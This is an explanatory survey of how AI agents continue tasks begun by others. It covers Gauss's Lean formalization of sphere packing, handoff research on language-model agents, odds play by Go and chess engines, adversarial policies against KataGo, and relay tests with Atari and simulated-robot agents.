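# How AI agents take over tasks that others have begun

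## What changes when an agent starts from someone else's position

An AI agent is a program that tries to complete a task by choosing actions, such as moves in a game, forces on a robot's joints or, if the agent uses a language model, commands and messages. Developers mostly train and test agents on tasks that the agents start and finish themselves. In use, an agent often has to continue a task that a person or another program has partly done.

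In early 2026, Math, Inc.'s AI system Gauss took over a mathematics project that people had begun. Since March 2024, a group around Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska had been translating Viazovska's solution of the sphere packing problem in eight dimensions into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics line by line. The problem asks how densely equal balls can fill space. Lean lets an author leave a hole in a proof and fill it later, and the project still had holes. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss started from the group's code and written plan of the proof and filled all the holes in five days. The code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. The maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project then checked, among other things, that Gauss had not altered any of the definitions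 it started from. This check mattered because Lean certifies only that a theorem follows from its definitions, so it would also have accepted a proof about a slightly different notion of density.

Most of the vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, by which an agent chooses its next action. A *state* is everything about the task and its surroundings that affects what happens next. For language-model agents, *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) defines the state as the task, the condition of the environment, the history the agent can see, and the number of actions it has left. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, including a language model's messages and tool calls. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) supplies the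 remaining terms. The *predecessor* (here Hariharan's group) worked on the task first, the *successor* (here Gauss) takes over, and the *handoff* is the transfer of the unfinished task between them.

### Excellent from the start, arbitrary elsewhere

A learning algorithm shifts a policy towards whatever earned more reward, and a policy earns reward only in the states it visits. Write d(s) for how often a policy visits state s in a run from the usual start, and r(s, a) for the reward it collects there by taking action a. Its expected total is then

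J = Σ d(s) · r(s, a), summed over all states.

If the policy never visits some state X, then d(X) = 0, and replacing its action at X with any other, even a disastrous one, does not change J. Training from that start therefore does not directly affect what the policy does at X.

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explore-Go* that an agent with a single, fixed task needs to act optimally only in the states that an optimal policy visits, and that learning to do well anywhere else is "a wasted effort" that uses up the network's capacity. A handoff breaks the assumption that the task is fixed, because somebody else decides where the agent begins.

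An agent's actions in states it has not visited are not entirely arbitrary. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so habits learned in visited states carry over to others, including accidental habits. Weltevrede and colleagues built a small cross-shaped grid in which an agent had to walk to the centre, with four training tasks that differed in starting place and background colour. Along the best routes from those starts, the colour perfectly predicted the right move, so an agent that trained mainly on those routes was not penalised for relying on it. That agent did badly when the background had a new colour. An agent that first wandered about, and so also practised on squares off the best routes, coped with the new colour.

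Suppose two policies, A and B, each complete every delivery when a warehouse robot starts at the loading dock with an empty gripper. Tests from the dock cannot distinguish them, no matter how many are run. Now suppose a human operator hands over control when the robot is halfway down an aisle and already holding a box. Under policy A, the robot carries the box to its shelf, but under policy B it tries to pick up another box and stalls because its gripper is full. If 10% of real deliveries begin this way and the rest begin at the dock, policy A succeeds in 100% of deliveries and policy B in 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%.

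The gap always equals the share of tasks that begin at X, so its size depends on the workplace. Testing from starting points sampled from real work would eventually reveal it, but if 10% of tasks begin at X, a set of 20 runs would still miss X about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). Starting both policies at X shows the difference between them immediately.

Ordinary scores are hard to interpret even when they differ. Liu and Qian describe two versions of an agent with the same household task. One ends up at the wrong cabinet with raw beef, while the other has cooked the beef and put it on the table. The second may have reached a better position, or be better at finishing from any given position, or both. The final score does not separate these possibilities, because each version faces only the states that its own actions produced. Liu and Qian call this the "endogenous state problem"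 and propose to solve it by letting both versions continue from identical copies of one state.

### Which states make a fair test

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts the states of an environment by whether an agent would or could reach them from its usual start. On-policy states are those the agent has a more than negligible probability of reaching when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states are those the agent's own policy rarely or never reaches, but some other policy could. Unreachable states are valid under the rules of the environment, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the start.

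One example of an unreachable state comes from Amidar, a video game in which the player scores by tracing the line segments of a grid. Researchers filled in one segment before the first move, which cannot happen in normal play. This left the board at least as close to completion as usual, but the trained agent collected roughly a tenth of its usual reward.

Handoffs mostly produce states that are off-policy for the successor, because the predecessor's actions led to them. The same states may have been routine for the predecessor. Some handoffs produce states that the successor could not have reached at all, such as when a human with wider permissions has edited a database by hand.

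An agent that takes over a task may inherit a state from which no agent could succeed. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, call a state *controllable* if, roughly, at least one policy can still reach the goal or a high reward from it. Their example is a self-driving system that takes over from a human in the middle of a journey. If the car has already gone off a cliff, any driver would fail, so an evaluator learns nothing about the system from its failure. If the test includes only controllable states, a failure can be attributed to the successor. A controllable state need not be reachable from the start of the task. Witty and colleagues describe a grid with a corner that no agent can reach from the start, although an agent placed there could easily walk to the goal.

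The hard part is knowing that a state is controllable, meaning that success is still possible from it. Lan and colleagues took states from the middle of other trained agents' successful runs, a method they call relay evaluation, and reasoned that success was evidently possible from those states. Liu and Qian, working in a simulated household, enumerated every continuation of one or two actions and kept the states that were exactly two actions from success, with enough actions left to get there. Their check is stricter, but it needs an environment that software can reset and replay. Drawing only on successful runs favours positions in which the predecessor was doing well, whereas a successor in real work will often inherit a bad position that is recoverable but that no successful run passed through.

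### Positions a strategy would itself avoid

Game theorists met the same problem decades earlier. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move for every position in which the player might have to choose, including positions that the plan itself avoids. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Because this condition depends only on what players would receive given everyone else's plan, an equilibrium can include absurd instructions for positions that never come up.

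A shop has a monopoly, and a rival is deciding whether to open next door. If the rival stays out, the shop earns 2 and the rival 0. If the rival enters, the shop can either share the market, so that both earn 1, or start a price war, so that both lose 1. "Stay out" and "fight if they enter" form a Nash equilibrium, because the rival prefers 0 to a loss and the shop gets its 2 without fighting. But if the rival did enter, the shop would do better to abandon its plan and share the market.

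In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter equilibrium to rule out such instructions. It requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every self-contained remainder of the game, whether or not play reaches it. This requirement proved too weak because, as Selten (1974) explained in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, difficulties could remain in unreached parts of a game. A player who cannot tell which of several positions has arisen may face a choice that does not begin a subgame, so the 1965 requirement does not apply to that choice separately.

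The stricter concept is known as trembling-hand perfection. If each player has a tiny probability of making an unintended move, every position is sometimes reached, and a bad instruction lowers the player's average payoff wherever it sits in the plan. If the rival enters by mistake with probability ε, the plan to fight earns the shop 2ε less on average than the plan to share. This rules out the threat for any ε above zero. Selten defined a perfect equilibrium by letting the probability of such mistakes shrink towards zero, and showed that every finite game in which players forget nothing has at least one.

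In the earlier formula, a tremble makes d(X) positive. A handoff does too, but someone else causes it, and its probability is seldom vanishingly small. The parallel doesn't provide a training method, because Selten's condition defines which plans are acceptable for ideal players who can work out the best reply anywhere. A learned policy has to acquire a good reply at X from experience or transfer one from elsewhere.

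### What a language-model agent inherits

The warehouse robot inherits more or less a physical position. A language-model agent inherits the state of the world (files, database entries, messages already sent), a record of earlier work, and a set of commitments, and these can conflict with one another.

The record is whatever the successor learns of the predecessor's run: the full log, a summary, structured notes or nothing. To isolate its effect, KC and Budathoki interrupted coding agents partway through a repair, froze the files, and gave successors identical files with different records. Successors with any kind of record typically needed fewer steps than those with the files alone. KC and Budathoki also instructed successors to treat the record as historical evidence and to inspect the files before relying on it. That seems right, since a note that the tests pass can be wrong.

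Even with a complete record of the earlier work, an agent that takes over a task must still work out its current state. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-5.4 the entire history of 739 artificial half-finished tasks, and it met every requirement in 57.9% of them. Missing information cannot explain the failures, because the model had the full history. When the researchers supplied the correct target state directly, the figure rose to 85.3%. Part of that rise comes from being given answers, so it overstates how much GPT-5.4 loses by having to interpret the history itself.

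Commitments are the easiest to overlook, because they may not change anything in the environment. In *Do Not Restart*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model picks invoice INV-42 and the user confirms it. No tool has run and no database has changed, but a successor that takes over then is no longer free to choose another invoice. If the handoff comes after the payment but before the receipt is sent, the choice of invoice and the payment are both fixed, and the receipt is still owed. A successor that restarts may pay twice, while one that checks only the accounts will see a paid invoice and may well conclude that the job is done. Deng and colleagues therefore require a valid continuation to be executable from the present state, to preserve what is fixed, and to complete what is open.

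Gauss inherited looser commitments, which Lean does not check. The human group had wanted a readable, reusable library that would help people understand the proof. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* adds that the group had planned to base a student's thesis on part of the work. Hariharan and colleagues write that Gauss took a more direct route, which did not fully comply with the project's objectives. It re-proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 and repeated patterns that a human would have factored out. Cutting the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating the proof.

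### Cope, keep, reject

A successor therefore has to cope with a state that its own policy would seldom have produced, while keeping the parts of the earlier work that are binding and rejecting the parts that are wrong. The two warehouse policies differ only in how well they cope with such a state, and an agent that does this very well can still pay an invoice twice.

An agent can repeat a step its predecessor completed even when the record clearly shows it was done. Li and colleagues examined 19 order-handling tasks in which the successor could see that its predecessor had already updated a delivery address. Six models produced 114 continuations from structured notes, and only two repeated the update, both on the same task. Repeating an address change does little damage, but repeating a payment would do more.

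*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one model takes over a conversation from another. One model answered nine questions about a short passage and another answered the tenth, with the passage in view throughout. In 16 of the 72 pairings of different models, the last answer scored measurably better or worse than when the second model had written the whole conversation itself; about four such differences would be expected by chance. DeepSeek-v3.2 lost about 4 points out of 100 when it followed the weaker GPT-5-nano, while GPT-5-nano gained about 4 when it followed Gemini 3 Flash. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the second model sometimes treats earlier answers as settled and stays consistent with them instead of going back to the text. The scores are consistent with this explanation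 but do not show which errors passed from one model to the next.

Deferring to earlier work helps a successor keep what is sound but makes it less likely to reject what is wrong. Deng and colleagues favor keeping. Their method preserves earlier commitments that the record supports, without checking whether they were wise. If the user had confirmed INV-42 because the first model misread the due date, a successor built this way would still pay it. Being more cautious about everything inherited would not be a good answer either, because the user's confirmation does limit what the successor may do on its own. How the successor should treat an earlier decision depends largely on who made it. The user's choice binds until the user changes it, but a successor that notices the misread date should tell the user before paying. The first model's reading of the date never had that authority, so the successor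 can check it against the invoice.

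## Go and chess programs that start from losing positions

Go and chess players have long evened out mismatched games by having the stronger player start from a losing position. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives extra points called *komi*, typically 7.5. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and puts several stones on the board before White's first move. In Nordic Go Dojo's *Table* of handicap values, the fifth stone is worth 12.5 points and the sixth 15.5. In chess, the stronger player gives odds by removing one of their own pieces before the game begins.

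A program that gives a handicap is like an agent that takes over a badly played game, but it receives only a position, with no record to interpret and no commitments to honor. Handicap games therefore test how well a program handles an unfamiliar state without also testing whether it keeps or rejects earlier work.

The strongest Go and chess programs learn mostly by self-play, in which a program plays both sides of many games and learns from the results. Two equal players almost never reach the starting position of a handicap game, although legal moves can lead there. In chess, a black knight could capture the rook on a1 and return to its starting square while White moved a knight out and back, which leaves the same position as when White gives rook odds. In Go, White would have to pass several times at the start. Nobody who is trying to win plays this way, so these positions are off-policy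 for a self-play program.

### Why good and bad moves look alike

Before neural networks, the leading Go programs judged a move by random playouts. The program finished the game many times from the resulting position, with more or less random moves, and counted how often it won. Monte Carlo tree search, which builds on this idea, gives more playouts to the moves that have done best so far. The program maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin, which makes sense in an even game because a half-point win counts as much as a larger one.

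Baudiš (2011) described how this method tends to produce "unstable and unreasonable" play when one side is far ahead or far behind, and traced the problem to a low signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose White is losing badly and has two candidate moves, with true winning chances of 1.0% and 1.2%, and the program runs 1,600 playouts for each. The standard error of an estimated chance p after n playouts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for the 1.0% move is about 0.25 percentage points, more than the 0.2 points between the moves. On average the better move wins about 19 playouts and the worse one 16, but in roughly a quarter of comparisons the worse move wins more.

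A value network estimates the winning chance directly from the position and gives the same estimate every time, so its errors are systematic, and averaging repeated estimates doesn't reduce them. If the network has learned from few handicap positions, it may rank two hopeless-looking moves wrongly, and a longer search won't necessarily help, because the search uses the same network to evaluate similar positions. Even an accurate estimate can be unhelpful. A network that learned from games between equals estimates the chance of beating an equal, which may be close to zero in a position where a much weaker human would soon go wrong.

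### Shifting the target

Baudiš compared several versions of *dynamic komi*, a remedy for random playouts. At the end of each playout, the program adds some imaginary points to its score before recording a win or a loss. A program that is 35 points behind can add 35 points, so that it counts a loss by less than 35 as a win.

To see why this helps, suppose the final scores of the playouts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. A 1.0% chance of winning then means that White is about 35 points behind on average, and the move with a 1.2% chance is about one point better. Once the program adds 35 points to White's score, the two moves win about 50% and 52.8% of playouts. The standard error has grown to 1.25 percentage points, but the gap between the moves has grown much more, so the worse move now comes out ahead in only about 6% of comparisons. The program has to remove the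 added points as the game goes on, because otherwise it would count a 34-point loss as a win.

Developers kept using dynamic komi for a while after Go programs adopted neural networks. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) describes Facebook's Go program, which used dynamic komi only when it faced five or more handicap stones. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) compares several versions of dynamic komi in CGI, a program with a value network. Without dynamic komi, CGI won 74% of its games against a fixed opponent at the smallest of four handicaps and 10.8% at the largest. It did better with versions that adjusted komi based on an estimate of the score.

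KataGo, an open-source Go program, goes further and makes the score part of what the program maximises. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defined the utility of a game that ends with a lead of x points as

U = (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where b is the width of the board and c is a weight that Wu set to 0.5 and later 0.4. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the final score that its network currently predicts. The arctan curve is steepest at x₀, so KataGo gains most from small, likely improvements on the expected result and little from gambling on a huge swing.

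In the earlier example of White's one-point improvement, with c = 0.4 and an expected loss by 35 points, the rise in winning chance from 1.0% to 1.2% adds 0.004 to the utility. The extra point adds 0.013, so most of the reason to prefer the better move now comes from the score. If x₀ had stayed at zero, the extra point would have added only 0.003.

Wu also changed which positions KataGo learned from. In 5% of self-play games, Black received free moves at the start, up to three on a full-sized board. In 90% of those games KataGo adjusted the komi to make the game even again, so only about one game in 200 was an uncompensated handicap game. In 2.5% of positions KataGo tried an alternative move, often one that a full search would have rejected, and learned how to answer it. KataGo also played out hopeless training games, which AlphaZero, the DeepMind program its method builds on, had resigned.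 It used less search in these games and gave them less weight in training. Wu wanted KataGo to be useful for analysing amateur games, in which both sides make mistakes that strong players never would. Wu thought these changes had little effect on KataGo's overall strength, and did not separately measure how much they improved its handicap play.

For a training run in 2020, KataGo's developers added games between unequal sides. The weaker side searched less but still played as well as it could, according to a post in the forum thread *KataGo new run* (2020). The network also received an input marking which side was stronger. In a real handicap game, KataGo searches with full effort for both sides but still marks one as stronger, so the network predicts moves and results for a mismatch.

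When they are losing, programs of this kind also play forcing moves that only postpone the loss. According to KataGo's documentation, networks learn this from self-play. Since 2023, KataGo's search has used an extra "optimistic" move predictor, trained mainly on positions where the player to move did unexpectedly well. This made KataGo 40 to 90 Elo points stronger. (On the Elo rating scale, used in chess and Go, a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.) The developers have not established the reason for the gain, but one of their several explanations is that a player who is about to do well rarely makes delaying moves.

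The program SAI learned to play Go on the smaller 9-by-9 board, both for a high score and with a handicap. *SAI* (2019) reports that the program beat a professional-level player despite a substantial handicap.

### Playing for the opponent's mistakes

A Go program that loses by 20 points instead of 35 has still lost. The score is useful to a program that is behind because a smaller deficit usually takes fewer opponent mistakes to overturn, but it is only a rough guide. Chess has no score margin to use in this way.

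In a lost position, a perfect opponent wins whatever the player does, so a search that assumes perfect replies gives every move the same value. Selten's 1965 requirement that a strategy be optimal in every subgame doesn't help either, because every move is a best reply when all of them lose. To prefer one move to another, the player needs some idea of which mistakes the opponent is likely to make.

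Suppose White is a rook down and can exchange queens, which leads to an endgame that Black wins with almost any sensible moves. White can instead keep the position complicated, so that Black must find the only winning reply ten times in a row. If Black finds each one 95% of the time, Black will miss at least one in about 40% of games (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Both choices lose against a perfect opponent. Whether a position is controllable, meaning that some policy can still succeed from it, therefore depends on the opponent.

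The grandmaster Matthew Sadler similarly says that in odds chess, creating and keeping tension matters more than playing the best moves, and that the side giving odds often has to sacrifice even more material to get chances.

*The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced a crude opponent model to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on the AlphaZero method. The model is a *contempt* setting, which adjusts the network's estimated probabilities of a win, draw and loss for an assumed rating gap. For knight odds, the suggested setting was a 250-point Elo advantage for Leela. The contempt setting changes how the program values positions, but it doesn't predict which moves a human will overlook.

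*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports the first success in training a network specially for odds games. Volunteers took an existing Leela network and trained it further on knight-odds games between Leela and an engine that imitated strong human play. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the project's odds-playing programs from home, explains in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the networks needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games each, and that starting from scratch would have taken millions. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, adds in the same thread that the two sides never switch colours. The network therefore learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other, and can look for moves that humans tend to miss.

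Even with such a network, Leela played best at queen odds when it searched about 800 positions per move, and it got worse when it searched far more. Its search builds a tree of possible continuations and returns most often to the moves that look best for whoever is to move. The longer it searches, the more reliably it finds the opponent's correct replies, and the closer it comes to assuming a perfect opponent. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixed this by changing the search only at positions where the opponent is to move. After a set number of visits to such a position, the search freezes the proportions in which it has tried the opponent's moves. If three of the first five visits went to a blunder, about 60% of later visits will too, however clearly the search has by then refuted it. Leela's own moves still get the full benefit of a longer search.

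Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

The bottom row is good evidence that the opponent model matters, because the amount of search was the same in both columns. Joshi estimates a gain of about 150 Elo points against humans online. However, a program that relies on its opponent's mistakes can also play bad moves itself. Mcgowan says that the project now splits each search between ordinary exploration and the frozen proportions, and that a long search still eventually refutes the program's own tricks.

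### Results against strong players

Before these networks, the chess program Komodo had played three matches at knight odds against grandmasters and scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. In 2024 the first specialised Leela network played 18 games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. Marcogio9 reports 14 wins for Leela, 2 draws and 2 losses.

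In spring 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, started with an extra knight in 16 blitz games against Leela. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that Leela won 14–2. Nakamura won one game and drew two, a better result than the 4% that players in the world's top 50 had scored in 80 earlier games against the same version, according to Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reported that Nakamura later lost 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook but drew a match of even faster games with an extra queen.

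Most of these games were very fast, and humans make more mistakes when they have three minutes for a whole game. In a November 2025 tournament, strong players at the Jerusalem chess club had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives Leela's result at rook odds as 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses against players with an average rating of 2166, a performance rating of 2321. In blitz at the same odds, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, its performance rating was 2909. The difference of nearly 600 points is somewhat more than the usual gap between slow and fast chess. Every human who won a rook-odds game had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by the website Lichess. The report estimates that at the tournament's slower speed, rook odds make a fair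 match for an international master rated about 2400, and knight odds for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600.

In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half in 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human only a knight. International masters and a grandmaster did so badly on the first day that Kaufman allowed slower games, with three minutes plus one second a move. Even then, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, came out ahead, winning 20 to 14. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman estimates that the program performs at about 2580 on the international blitz scale at that speed. When the project launched this version, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated its Lichess rating at 2250 in rapid games. Kaufman's 2026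 estimate is 2800 in blitz, though part of the difference comes from the faster games.

This version used a network trained for rook odds, and it played well from a starting position that nobody had specially prepared it for. Leela often aimed for closed positions in which the human could not see how to win without giving material back, and humans who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average. Kaufman expects its results to get worse with every minute added to the clock. A second challenge, in which Leela starts without its two knights, opened on 21 March 2026.

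### Lost positions that look like wins

A program that gives odds starts from a position it can correctly rate as bad, but strong Go programs overrate some positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes an attack on KataGo by a program built only to beat it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, called a *cyclic group*, around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

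The attack worked even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, so a search that large did not correct the network's misjudgement. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack by hand and beat a range of superhuman Go programs. Good human players handle these positions easily. The positions can arise in legal play, but self-play had evidently not taught KataGo to judge them.

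KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests how well this worked. The researchers trained a new version of the attack against the December 2023 network, and it won 65% of games. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from this attack as well, and the researchers trained another attack, which used a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The original attack had won more often against the undefended network, so retraining had helped, but KataGo had learned to handle the particular rings in its training data better than rings in general. The tests did not cover networks newer than May 2024.

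These win rates don't measure how often KataGo would fail if it took over an ordinary game from a human, because the attackers searched for the positions it handled worst. But they show that a program can be superhuman from the usual starting position and still lose from a position that a competent amateur would handle correctly.

Joshi gives a chess example of how self-play leaves such gaps. In one position, Leela's network rated the result of a pawn advance as almost even, at 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, while a deeper search rated it −0.82, close to a certain loss. An ordinary search detects the problem and avoids the advance, so the resulting position never appears in a training game and the network never learns to judge it. With search-contempt, Leela played the advance. Joshi therefore suggests using the method to generate training games and outlines a schedule, but did not train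 a network that way.

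## Video-game and simulated-robot agents started partway through another's run

Video games and physics simulators make handoffs easy to study because software can save a run at any moment and let a different agent continue from there. Most of these experiments date from 2015 to 2023. Their agents were small neural networks that learned a single task from scratch, so their failure rates don't predict how often a current agent would fail. The test methods are still more useful, as is some of the evidence about why agents fail and which kinds of practice help.

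### Taking over a human's game

In 2015, the best-known program for playing Atari video games was DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN. It estimated from the screen how much reward would follow each joystick action and usually took the action with the highest estimate. The Atari emulator is deterministic, so an agent could in principle score well by memorizing one sequence of actions. The usual test did little to prevent this, because the agent only did nothing for a short random time before taking control.

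Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a harder test called *human starts*. They recorded a professional player in each of 49 games and picked 100 random moments from the recordings. The agent took over at each moment and played until the game ended or 30 minutes had passed, including the time the human had played. Only points the agent won itself counted. The researchers rescaled the scores so that random play scored 0% and a human professional 100%.

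DQN often did far worse from human starts. In Alien its score fell from 43% to 7%. In Asterix it earned 6,012 points from the usual start, compared with 210 for random play, but only 125 from human starts, compared with 165 for random play. From human starts, DQN did worse than random play in seven games, though it had beaten random play in all seven from the usual start. But it stayed above the professional's level in Pong, Freeway and Breakout.

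van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, used the same test on an improved program, Double DQN. They had found that DQN systematically overestimates future reward. DQN learns by comparing each estimate with a target, and the target includes the highest of its estimates for the next state. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose that m actions are equally good and that the error in each estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. Larger errors make the bias larger, and errors tend to be larger in states the agent has seldom visited. Double DQN lets one network choose the action and an older copy of that network estimate its value, so the two are less likely to share an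 error.

These are the median scores over the 49 games. Gorila is a version of DQN that Nair and colleagues trained with 100 copies playing in parallel.

| Program | Usual start | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| Gorila | 96% | 78% |
| Double DQN | 114.7% | 88.4% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because games from the usual start lasted at most five minutes and the human reference scores differed between the tests (in Seaquest the reference doubled). Comparing the programs with one another is safer, since the change was the same for all three. DQN lost about half of its median score, Double DQN a quarter and Gorila a fifth. Nair and colleagues suggest that Gorila's score fell less because its 100 copies had visited more states. Double DQN differed from DQN only in how it calculated its targets, so more accurate estimates probably explain why it lost less.

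### What broke an agent in Amidar

Human starts change many things at once, so it's hard to tell from them which change an agent can't handle. To find out, Witty and colleagues built an editable version of Amidar, the game in which filling in a single line segment reduced an agent's reward by about nine-tenths.

To create off-policy states, the researchers had four people play 30 games each, and the agent took over after 100 to 900 steps. It also took over from other agents with different networks or training, and from itself after 10 or 20 random moves. To create unreachable states, the researchers edited the game before the first move by removing up to four of the five enemies, shifting one enemy along its path, adding a line segment, filling in up to four segments, or putting the player in a new place.

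The agent's games ended sooner after these edits than after the off-policy starts. It did worst with filled segments and new player positions, where it mostly stood still and often lost without tracing a single segment. These versions of the game were not much harder, since an agent trained only on games with filled segments earned 77% of the original agent's usual reward, and one trained on new player positions earned 90%. But an agent trained on games without enemies earned only 14%, so a low score in that version is weak evidence of poor generalisation.

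When the agent began from the usual start, its estimates of future reward were about right on average. In off-policy and unreachable states, they were always too high, even though its training included the Double DQN correction for overestimation. The agent also earned the least reward in the states where it overestimated most. These estimates would have misled anyone who used them to decide whether the agent could safely take over.

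Longer training slightly reduced the agent's ability to cope with unfamiliar states, but beginning each training game with 50 random actions nearly doubled its reward from human starts and in all the edited games. The agent trained this way also did better than the original from the usual start.

A larger study found the same fragility in other Atari agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) edited games while they ran, mostly to make them easier. In one version of Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stood still. About 130 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried an edited one. They improved in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, which coped best among the agents that learned directly from the screen, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15. Across a wider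 set of edited games, however, its average score was still above the human expert's.

In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can learn to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Such an agent wins the normal game but stops winning if someone hides that paddle or holds it still. A handoff usually doesn't change how the game works, as these edits do, but it can also break such a shortcut if the shortcut works only in situations that the agent's own play produces.

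### A relay between walking robots

Lan and colleagues turned the exchange between agents into a systematic test called relay evaluation. They used four robots in a physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and the human-like Humanoid. A run normally lasts 1,000 steps, but the simulator ends it early if the robot falls.

For each robot, they trained ten agents with each of four methods, 160 agents in all. PPO learns only from an agent's latest runs. SAC and TD3 also reuse older experience, and SAC rewards an agent for varying its actions. The fourth is a variant of PPO (called SA-PPO on Humanoid and ATLA-PPO on the other robots) that trains agents to tolerate small errors in what they observe.

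Each agent took a turn as the "stranger" whose runs the others continued. It made 200 runs, and the researchers kept the 100 with the highest reward and drew five states from each. The other agents continued from those states and had to avoid falling for 500 steps. This table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in a fall when an agent continued its own run and when it continued that of another agent trained by the same method.

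| Robot | SAC, own run | SAC, stranger's run | PPO, own run | PPO, stranger's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.92% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 0.78% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.37% | 32.6% | 0.85% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.63% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The columns for an agent's own runs show that the stranger itself almost always stayed up from these states, so the states were controllable. The agents in each pair of columns share the same robot, task and training method, and differ only in the random numbers used in training. Some agents took over far better than others, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for SAC on Humanoid.

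SAC usually did best, and Lan and colleagues think this is because it encourages exploration. However, the PPO agents trained for one million steps and the SAC and TD3 agents for three million, so the difference between PPO and the others may be partly due to the difference in training length.

Training SA-PPO agents against small errors in observation did not prepare them for a handoff. On Humanoid, they fell in 77% of attempts when they took over from one another. They were also the hardest agents to take over from. SAC agents that did so fell in 84% of attempts and TD3 agents in 96%, although the SA-PPO agents themselves fell in only 0.12% of continuations from the same states.

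### Why the robots fell

To see why this happened, Lan and colleagues watched the SAC agents run. Each agent kept Humanoid balanced by holding its upper body in a particular posture, which differed from agent to agent. A successor therefore had to move the body from the previous agent's posture into its own without losing balance. When the researchers plotted states from six agents in two dimensions using t-SNE, each agent's states formed a nearly separate cluster. This method keeps similar states together but doesn't preserve larger distances, so the plot can't show how different the postures were.

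The timing of the falls fits this explanation. When SAC agents took over Humanoid from other SAC agents, more than half of the falls came within 50 steps and about four-fifths within 100. The agents mostly fell while changing posture, and those that got through the change ran almost as well as the agents they had replaced.

Speed probably matters too. The SA-PPO agents earned the highest reward of any Humanoid agents, and reward in these tasks depends partly on running fast. Lan and colleagues also trained SAC strangers with randomly chosen settings, some of which produced slower runners. Ordinary SAC agents fell in only 17% of attempts when they took over from these strangers, and the researchers suggest that slower runs are easier to take over. Relay evaluation keeps only each stranger's best runs, so it probably includes more fast states that are hard to continue from than a random sample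 would.

Ant was the easy case because its four legs make it hard to fall over. An agent that takes over can hold the wrong posture for a while and still have time to correct it. But relay evaluation counts only falls as failures, so an agent that stayed upright but made poor progress would have passed.

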